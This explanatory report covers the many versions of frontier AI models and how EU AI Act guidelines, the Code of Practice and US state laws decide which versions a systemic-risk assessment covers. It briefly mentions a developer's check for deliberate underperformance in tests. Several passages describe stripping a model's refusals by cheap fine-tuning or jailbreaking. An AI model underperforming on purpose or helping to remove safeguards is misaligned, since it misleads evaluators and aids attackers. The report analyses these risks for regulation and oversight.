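# Versions of frontier AI models and which of them a systemic-risk assessment must cover

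## Why one AI model exists in many versions

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose abilities are among the most advanced of its time. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They usually save several copies of the weights during training, train some copies further for particular jobs, and offer customers the model with different tools and safeguards. A model version is one of these forms, distinguished from the others by its weights, tools, settings or safeguards.

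Laws and company policies call on developers to assess the risks of "the model". Since versions of a model differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do, someone has to decide which versions the term covers, which to test, and when a change requires a new assessment. The European Union has addressed these questions most directly, in a code of practice for the most capable models. The main comparisons are US state laws and developers' own safety policies.

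### Versions with different weights

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across a very large collection, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each batch to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. During pre-training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training.

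A developer can turn one base model into several versions for different purposes by training copies of it further, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. The makers of OLMo 3, a language model, publish the intermediate stages of this training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve versions of OLMo 3: the base model, three stages of an "Instruct" line for ordinary conversation, three stages of a "Think" line that reasons at length before answering, and five variants made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

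Companies that keep their weights secret have branches too. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check for deliberate underperformance in its tests of that model. The 1,000 test transcripts in the sample came from two partly trained checkpoints, the final model and a helpful-only version. (Anthropic calls all of these "snapshots", a word that more often means a dated release that customers can request by name.)

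A helpful-only version follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Developers make it for testing, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could have done. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, reports a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of the capability needed to run one autonomously. The fully trained version refused, which is evidence about its safety training but not about its capability.

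Developers also make cheaper versions of a model. In distillation, they train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In compression, they store each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but loses some precision. The effect of compression can be easy to miss when comparing models. In the same study that covers OLMo 3, the two smaller models of Alibaba's Qwen3 family ran at 16-bit precision and the two larger ones with weights cut to 4 bits, so any difference between small and large partly reflects compression. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller variant still legally counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it did.

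When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can make their own versions. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes public hubs where organisations download other people's fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training. The paper sampled nine checkpoints from one small model family and five from another, out of a pool that ranged from coding assistants to models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. The researchers picked well-documented models by hand, so the sample shows the range of what people publish but is weak evidence of how common each kind is. Most people who modify models this way do not take on a model provider's duties in the EU, because the European Commission's guidelines apply those duties only to modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute.

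### Versions with the same weights

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a test for telling a model from a system. On their definition, a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. A system adds an interface and everything else that connects the model to the world. The system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), a searchable document store and the setting that controls randomness are not part of the model, but a small trained adapter attached to otherwise frozen weights is. Filters are harder to classify because some, such as a list of banned words, contain no trained parameters, while others are themselves neural networks.

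At least one court has already used this distinction to decide legal responsibility. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers, not the underlying model, because components they had built around it had drawn out the behaviour.

A risk assessment that covered only a model's weights would leave out too much, because the system prompt and settings used with them can change results substantially. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app than through the API (the programming interface for developers) with no system prompt. Reasoning effort, which controls how much computing a model uses before it answers, also matters. On prompts designed to induce errors, OpenAI's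 mid-priced model Terra erred 16.7% of the time at low effort and 4.3% at maximum effort, according to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can improve performance more than a new model generation does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an "Ultra" mode that splits a job among several copies working as sub-agents. Huxiu's *GPT-5.6系列正式发布，三款模型分层亮相* (2026) reports that on a test of command-line work, the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 88.0%, Sol scored 88.8%, and Sol in Ultra mode scored 91.9%. The new generation therefore added 0.8 points, and Ultra mode added another 3.1. This is only one benchmark, and scores near the top leave little room to separate models, but the result is enough to doubt that a test of plain Sol shows how Sol performs in Ultra mode.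 OpenAI does make a similar inference for GPT-5.5 Pro, which the GPT-5.5 system card, as quoted by 4o4 AI, describes as the same underlying model running several lines of reasoning in parallel. In the card, OpenAI "generally" treats the plain version's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's.

Filters block some requests before they reach the model and some answers before they reach the user. An outside tester often can't tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* acknowledges that its results for commercial systems mix the two. Access tiers determine who gets which version, and when. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Google first gave the model to selected cybersecurity experts, with plans to add trusted partners, and later opened it to its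 highest-paying subscribers and to paying API customers.

A model's surroundings also change inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, each with a different balance of safeguards: research in sealed-off computing environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. Some versions are never released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

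| Kind of version | What differs | Different weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Point reached in training | Yes |
| Fine-tuned or reinforcement-trained version | Purpose of the later training | Yes |
| Distilled copy | A smaller model that imitates a larger one | Yes |
| Compressed copy | Precision of the stored numbers | Yes, slightly |
| Helpful-only version | No training to refuse | Yes |
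| System prompt | Standing instructions | No |
| Tools and scaffolding | What the model can reach, and how often it can try | No |
| Reasoning effort | Computing spent per answer | No |
| Filters | Which requests and answers get through | No, though a filter may have trained weights of its own |
| Access tier | Who can use the version | Not necessarily |

### Why product names are a poor guide

The names on a price list don't reliably distinguish one model from another, because one name can cover several models and the same model can appear under several names.

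A developer can release one set of weights under two names. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic described the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as "two configurations" of one model. The price list shows Fable and Mythos as separate products at the same price, but the important difference between them is how much each will help with an attack.

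One name can also refer to more than one model. In OpenAI's naming scheme, a number marks the generation and a word such as Sol, Terra or Luna marks the tier, so "Terra" can mean GPT-5.6 Terra or the newer GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI places the newer Terra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger thresholds in its safety policy. It gave no model that designation before September 2026, months after the older Terra came out. A company that approved "Terra" that summer approved only the older model.

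Quoting a model's full name and number helps identify the version, but not completely. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. Those models therefore had successive versions under the same name. New weights are the obvious explanation, although a revised system prompt or filter could also change a score.

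### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The provider, the company legally responsible for the model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider may argue at that point that its model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

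Training compute is a property of the weights, so system prompts, tools and effort settings do not add to it, however much more dangerous they make the model in use. The trigger for the duties therefore depends on the weights, even though a good part of the risk comes from how the model is set up and used.

The European Union's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks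 later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of recent safety incidents.

Article 55 contains no rule about versions. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more detailed. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, hereafter the Code, applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A recital extends the assessment beyond the model's weights to the surrounding software and the computing available when the model is in use.

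Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET also wrote that signing brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, which slightly overstates the effect of signing. Article 55 gives that presumption to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, and lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists.

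### Why nobody can test every version

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one model in three ways, for general chat, coding and customer service. Each fine-tuned version has four effort settings, three tool options (none, web search, or full control of a computer) and two levels of safeguards, one for the public and one for verified organisations. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations from only three sets of weights.

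This count is for a small product line and leaves out the checkpoints, the helpful-only version and every system prompt that a customer might write. One more on/off option would double it from 72 to 144. The Code also requires providers to always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testing each of the 72 combinations separately for each risk would take 288 tests. Some methods are too slow for a developer to use 72 times before a release, such as the human uplift studies on CSET's list, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

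The quickest alternative is to test only the default version, which here might be general chat at medium effort, with no tools and full safeguards. That would miss the coding version with control of a computer, maximum effort and reduced safeguards, which an assessor would check first for cyberattack risk. A better approach is to test the default plus eight versions that each differ from it in one way (two other fine-tunes, three other efforts, two other tool sets and one other safeguard level), which covers every option in nine tests. These tests would still miss dangers that arise only when options are combined, such as a coding model that becomes dangerous once it has both control of a computer and enough effort to plan a long attack.

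For deliberate misuse, a developer can reasonably assume that risk rises with effort, with tools and with the removal of safeguards. Three tests would then be enough, one for each fine-tune at maximum effort, with tools and without safeguards. But the assumption does not hold for every risk. GPT-6.1 Terra made about four times as many errors at low effort as at maximum, and the Code lists poor reliability among the possible sources of systemic risk. OpenAI chose the test prompts to provoke errors, so the figures don't give a rate for ordinary use. Still, a developer that worries about both attackers and accidents would have to test at both low and maximum effort.

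## When a modified model counts as a new model in law

The EU's AI Act has no test for when a modified model becomes a new one. One recital states that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", but doesn't specify how much modification that takes. The distinction matters because most of a provider's duties apply to each model separately. The provider of a new model must write technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and, if the model may carry systemic risk, notify the Commission and start a risk assessment. If the model is a new version of an existing one, the provider updates what it already has.

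Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that changes its own model still has the same model. An outsider who changes it can become the provider of the modified model, but normally only after using a very large amount of computation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

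### Changes by the original provider

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the "large pre-training run", the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Any later work on the model by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

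Under the lifecycle rule, the developer in the earlier example, which fine-tuned one base model for chat, coding and customer service, has one model, even if it spends another year training the coding version. The Commission's reason is that providers develop models in repeated, overlapping steps, such as distillation, compression and merging the weights of several versions, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

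This means that providers never have to start again, but their duties continue throughout the model's life. The Commission expects them to keep assessing systemic risk, with some measures running continuously and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. They also have to keep adding up the model's training compute. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, and later uses 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the provider must notify the Commission.

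The rule is most generous to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, because the Commission applies their two extra years for compliance to the entire lifecycle. Read literally, the rule would let a company that released a model in July 2025 keep training it, release a much stronger version in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that pre-trained an equally strong model from scratch in 2026 would have to comply immediately, even if its model posed no greater risk.

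The rule doesn't clearly settle some cases. The Commission gives no minimum size for a "large" pre-training run. If a provider trains last year's weights on trillions of new words, it could call this later development of the old model, while a regulator could call it a second foundational run. Merging weights from two separate pre-training runs raises a similar problem, because the result has two possible starting points.

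It is even less clear when a distilled model counts as a new model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques by which a provider develops "a model", which suggests that a smaller model distilled from a larger one can belong to the same lifecycle. But a small model that goes through its own large pre-training run would seem to start a new lifecycle. The guidelines' annex on counting compute doesn't resolve the question, because it lets a provider leave out the compute that went into the larger "parent" model whether or not the two are legally the same model.

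### What the Commission dropped from its draft

The European Commission started with a stricter approach. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025, distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". A provider would have created a distinct model by carrying out another large pre-training run or by modifying an existing model heavily enough. Any other model the provider built on the same pre-training run would have been a version.

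"Heavily enough" meant using more than a third of the compute at which a model falls into the relevant legal class. The draft set that threshold at 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, so a modification using more than roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would have created a distinct model for the ordinary duties. For the systemic-risk duties, the threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP, and the AI Office would have presumed a significant change in systemic risk if a modification used more than roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

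The April draft's thresholds were fixed amounts of compute, so they would have become easier to exceed as models grew. Suppose a provider trains a model with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then uses another 5 × 10²⁴, about 1% of the original compute, on reinforcement learning. The April draft would have treated the result as a distinct model with a separate systemic-risk assessment, while the July guidelines treat it as the same model. The Commission did not give the growth of training runs as its reason for the change, but a rule that counted a model as new after a 1% addition of compute would have been difficult to keep.

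| Situation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Provider modifies its own model | Distinct model above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP (ordinary duties) or 3 × 10²⁴ (systemic-risk duties) | Same model, however much compute the provider adds |
| Outsider modifies an ordinary general-purpose model | Outsider becomes a provider above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Outsider becomes a provider above a third of the original's training compute |
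| Outsider modifies a model with systemic risk | Outsider takes on systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Outsider takes on systemic-risk duties above a third of the original's training compute |
| Outsider pushes a smaller model past 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Outsider takes on systemic-risk duties | No separate rule |

When the Commission dropped the category of distinct models, it also removed a clear trigger for a full new assessment. A provider can now double the compute behind a model without creating a new one, as long as the extra training doesn't amount to another large pre-training run. Whether such an upgrade needs a full new assessment depends on what counts as a "key decision" and on the Code's rules about updates. The draft also left ordinary new versions to the Code, but it set a compute threshold above which the provider had to do a full new assessment.

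The European Commission may amend or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) when experience or technology calls for it. In May 2026 the guidelines' web page still offered only the July 2025 text. The AI Office has since added answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, under those answers a modifier's duties depend on how extensive the change is and who has operational control of the result.

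### Changes by someone else

A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model, other than the original provider or someone acting on the provider's behalf. The European Commission regards a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most companies could not easily test for that, so the Commission adds an "indicative criterion" that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

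For an original model that took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is

4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The threshold is a very large amount of computation for a modification. The guidelines include sample calculations that assume chips run at half their peak speed, and one of them uses Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take almost a year to reach the threshold.

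Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original took, because the original provider hasn't told them. If they can't estimate it either, a fallback applies. For an original with systemic risk, the modifier uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For any other general-purpose model, the fallback is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. (The Commission raised the general-purpose criterion from 10²² to 10²³ between April and July, after deciding that several small research models among its examples were unrepresentative.)

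For the model in the example, the fallback threshold is 46 times lower than the ordinary one, and the same 10,000 chips would reach it in about eight days. A modifier that spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original model's compute. Modifiers of the largest models thus have good reason to estimate it, and original providers that keep their compute secret can leave their customers with a much lower threshold.

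The Commission allows two methods of estimation. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other works from the model's design. For the common "transformer" type of language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Estimates can be off by up to 30%. If 4.6 × 10²⁶ is an estimate with that margin, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 2.0 × 10²⁶.

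Under the formula, a modifier who retrains a whole model without changing its size uses a third of the original compute when they train on a third as much data. One of the models in the guidelines' annex has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its modifier would have to use more than 12 trillion tokens to become a provider. The Commission moved from a fixed threshold to a relative one because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore allow much more new data on a small model than on a large one.

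A modifier of a model without systemic risk has to count only the compute that directly updates the weights. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must count nearly all the compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training examples written by another model). If it generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out tests of the finished model, experiments whose results it threw away, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

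If a modification to a model without systemic risk crosses the threshold, the modifier has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties. The April draft specified that this modifier would assess the modified model afresh, using whatever information it could get about the original. The July text doesn't repeat this, but a modifier could hardly assess the systemic risk of its changes separately from the rest of the model.

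Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer supplies the examples, but the weights stay on the developer's computers, so it can be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favour treating the developer as the modifier.

Those who modify older models also don't necessarily get the extra time to comply that the original provider has. Clifford Chance's briefing *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model from 2 August 2025 onwards, although the guidelines seem to avoid calling the result a new model. The original provider could make the same change and have until 2027 to comply.

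### Why a cheap modification can matter more than an expensive one

The one-third rule can miss important modifications because a change that takes little compute may still change a model's risk. For example, someone could use 10 million tokens to fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests, when the original training used 15 trillion. By the formula above, the fine-tuning would take less than a millionth of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold, but the modified model would be far more useful to people who want help with an attack. Models without refusals are already in circulation, as the earlier survey of public model hubs found.

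The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It mainly argues that the many companies that have to find out whether they are providers, some of them small, need a test they can apply easily. In the April consultation, it considered benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) too immature and called compute the best available measure for legal certainty. In its Q&A on the guidelines, it adds that a high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. These are good reasons to use compute to sort thousands of routine modifications, but they don't show that modifications below the threshold are safe.

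A better defence rests on who should be responsible. The European Commission places systemic-risk duties on whoever makes a modification above the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a modification will do. It would follow that the original provider can foresee smaller modifications and should cover them in its own assessment. The original provider would then be responsible for assessing the version with its refusals stripped out.

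This works reasonably well when the original provider hosts the model, because the provider can inspect customers' fine-tuning data, test the resulting models and cut off access. It works much less well for published weights, because even a provider that knows somebody will remove the model's refusals can't restore them on that person's computer.

A provider may also be unable to foresee all the effects of a modification. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would appear soon. A provider can still test likely modifications one by one, for example by removing the refusals itself, but it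 can't guarantee that every modification below the one-third threshold will stay within known limits.

The Commission could also answer the objection by relying on the wording of the guidelines. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure only indicates when it does. The Commission could therefore argue that a dangerous modification makes its author a provider even if it used little compute. However, it would struggle to persuade that author that the rule was clear. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions on both sides of the compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but they contain no such passage for modifications. The Commission's published answers also say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third.

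The AI Office's April draft played down the problem more, assuming that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The July text drops this assumption and says only that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and that more are likely to as modifiers use more compute. But the refusal example doesn't depend on modifiers using more compute than they do now.

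The final rule is weaker in one respect because it doesn't add the outsider's compute to the original's. Suppose an original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ at which the law presumes systemic risk, and an outsider adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. Under the April draft, the outsider would have taken on the systemic-risk duties, provided that it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to. Under the July guidelines, the outsider isn't a provider by the indicative criterion, because it added less than a third of the original compute (about 2.7 × 10²⁴). The original provider's own model is still below 10²⁵. Unless the Commission steps in, nobody has to assess the modified model's systemic risk, even though the law would presume that risk if a single company had done all the training. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

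### Deciding by how much the behaviour changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed that a regulator could treat a modified model as new if it behaves very differently from the original, regardless of who modified it or what the modification cost. The study belongs to a collection of outside reports, and the European Commission (2025) says the work behind the collection informed the July guidelines. However, the study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and the guidelines did not adopt the method it proposed.

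The AI Act has a test of this kind, but it applies to AI systems. A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, gives the example of repurposing a system for a high-risk area. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the test doesn't transfer well to general-purpose models, because these models have no intended purpose to alter.

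Their preferred alternative compares capability profiles. Evaluators test the original and the modified model in four broad cognitive domains and give each model a level in each domain. They then add up the differences:

d = |difference in domain 1| + |difference in domain 2| + |difference in domain 3| + |difference in domain 4|.

If d exceeds a chosen limit, the modified model counts as new. Because d adds the differences, successive changes in the same direction also add up. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a large upgrade into small ones, as long as the regulator kept comparing each version with the original.

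The choice of formula can decide whether a version counts as new. Suppose that version A improves by 0.3 in each of four domains, while version B improves by 1.0 in one domain and stays the same in the others. The differences add up to 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so with a limit of 1.1 only A would be new. The study also describes a measure that takes only the largest difference, which is 0.3 for A and 1.0 for B. With a limit of 0.5, only B would then be new. The researchers favour the sum because it reflects changes in all the domains. For systemic risk, the largest difference seems the better measure, because a large jump in one dangerous ability is a greater worry than a slight improvement in everything.

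The study's other method compares answers to individual questions. Two models can both get 80% of a test right while disagreeing about many of the questions, and a comparison of their total scores would miss this. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

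If two unrelated models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree by chance about 65% of the time. If the original and the modified model give the same answer 95% of the time, CAPA is about 0.86. If they agree only 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28, even though both models still score 80%.

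Comparing models' answers and comparing their capability profiles can give opposite results. A modified model may answer many questions differently and still have the same capability profile. Another may match the original on every easy and moderate question but do far better on the hardest ones, so that its answers change little while its capability increases a lot. Pacchiardi and colleagues lean towards capability profiles because breadth of capability defines a general-purpose model, and because a comparison of answers depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose.

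That preference leaves their proposal open to the same objection as the one-third rule. Removing a model's refusals changes which requests it complies with but may hardly change its capabilities, so a capability profile won't detect the change. The researchers recognise that a model's "propensities", and with them its risk, can shift while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work. Until those details are worked out, a regulator who adopted their main method would identify a new model if its general capabilities had increased, but could miss one that had started complying with requests for help with a bioweapon.

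The other difficulty is that testing every modified model would be a burden, so the researchers also look for signs of changed behaviour that take less work to check, such as the money, compute or data that went into the modification. They don't assume that any of these signs works. They propose to apply one method of modification at a time, in different strengths, to several models and see whether the sign predicts the change in capability profile. For compression, for example, evaluators could store a model's weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits and measure the profile each time. Compute would not be a useful sign there, since the study's table of measures marks it as not applicable to this kind of compression.

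The study contains no results from such experiments and leaves policymakers to set every limit. It is mainly useful for showing what evidence would justify a number like one third. The Commission based that number on an "expectation" that so much compute would change a model significantly. The expectation is plausible, but the guidelines cite no experiment that tested it, and the study gives reasons to think the compute needed would vary by method. Some kinds of fine-tuning achieve the same change with less compute than others, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

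### What US state laws count as new

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. As in the EU, a developer's later training can therefore push a model over the threshold. The law applies only to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so it wouldn't normally cover a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model.

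SB 53 differs from the EU guidelines in how it treats changes to a model that the law already covers. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Commission dropped this kind of trigger in July 2025. SB 53 doesn't define "new" or "substantially modified", and it gives no compute figure, behavioural test or examples for the latter. Instead, the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough, so two companies could make the same change to similar models and only one of them might owe a report.

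The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. For those models, this would have settled the question that the EU's lifecycle rule leaves unclear. New York later amended the act, largely to follow California's approach.

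## Which versions the EU Code of Practice counts towards a model's risk

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues use the glossary entry for "model" to define which versions count towards a model's risk. The word covers a group of versions when a provider assesses risk, but one version at a time when it compares models. The entry is in the Safety and Security chapter, one of the Code's three separately authored chapters published by the European Commission.

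### How the glossary defines "model"

In the Code, the context determines which of a model's versions the word "model" covers. For risk assessment and safeguards, it generally covers all versions that "in aggregate, constitute the systemic risk(s) stemming from the model". That includes every version that falls into one of three groups:

1. the most advanced versions
2. versions that correspond to the most advanced ones but have limited or no safeguards against systemic risk
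3. versions in wide use

These groups are a minimum, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is "the minimum required by the term referred to" and indicates what else belongs. For example, a provider might fine-tune a version for laboratory work and sell it, with full safeguards, to a few hundred customers. That version may not fit any of the three groups, but the provider has to count it if it adds to the risk of biological weapons.

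The definition is partly circular, because a provider has to know which versions contribute to the risk before it can say what "the model" is, but it finds this out by assessing the model. It can start with the three groups and add versions as it finds new risks. Samwald and colleagues allow for this, since they expect that a provider may have to repeat the steps of its risk analysis.

The definition matters most when the provider decides whether to go ahead. Under the Code, a provider may develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. Because "model" covers the whole group, a dangerous version that only 50 customers can use could make the model's risk unacceptable, even if the version everyone else uses is harmless. The provider could then restrict the dangerous version, withdraw it or add safeguards to it, and assess the model again, without necessarily having to withdraw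 the harmless version.

A provider can sometimes use one test for several of the versions that count towards a model's risk, because a recital says that providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. But the provider has to describe more versions than it tests. Its Model Report, the document it sends to the AI Office, must cover the versions that it sells or that anyone uses, and explain how their safeguards and risks differ.

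When the Code compares models, "model" means a single version. For example, a provider can skip some duties if a version is as safe as one already assessed. Providers must also protect a model's weights from theft unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Since the comparison is between single versions, a provider might not have to protect a small distilled version that is weaker than a downloadable model, but would still have to protect its flagship. Comparing whole groups of versions would be much harder, because the provider would first have to decide which version represents each group.

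### Why the definition names these three groups

The Code distinguishes between risks that grow with a model's capabilities and risks that grow with its reach. The risk of cyberattacks grows mainly with capabilities. The Code is concerned with models that make large-scale, sophisticated attacks easier or more damaging, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A single competent group of attackers could do enormous harm with a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, more than a million people could do with a model that can't. The assessment therefore has to include the most advanced version, even if few people use it.

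Testing the most advanced version as sold isn't enough, because testers learn little about a model's capability from a refusal. Attackers can get round its refusals by jailbreaking it (using a prompt or technique that defeats the safeguards), fine-tuning the refusals away or stealing the weights. The second group covers these cases. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities, which shows how much the provider is relying on its safeguards.

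The second group covers more than helpful-only versions. The glossary refers to safeguards "for systemic risk", so a version that blocks pornography but has no filter for weapons questions would still belong to it. The glossary also refers to security safeguards, which protect the weights from theft. A copy of the weights on a partner's poorly protected servers could therefore belong to the group even if the model refuses every harmful request.

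The glossary also doesn't require the provider to have made the version itself. The Code elsewhere lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk. Both points support the earlier argument that a provider should assess the version with its refusals removed, although the glossary doesn't settle the matter.

Harmful manipulation is one risk that grows with a version's number of users. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers, and lists a model's number of users among the sources of systemic risk. Suppose a free chat version has 100 million users and manipulates one in 100,000 of them over a year, while a research version has 100,000 users and manipulates one in 1,000. The free version manipulates 1,000 people and the research version 100, even though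 the research version manipulates users at 100 times the rate.

Both risks depend on more than one factor. It takes skill but little reach to mislead a single minister or to give a propagandist the means to run thousands of fake accounts. A cyber-capable model becomes more dangerous as more potential attackers gain access to it. A provider therefore has to consider all three groups for both risks, even if one group turns out to matter most.

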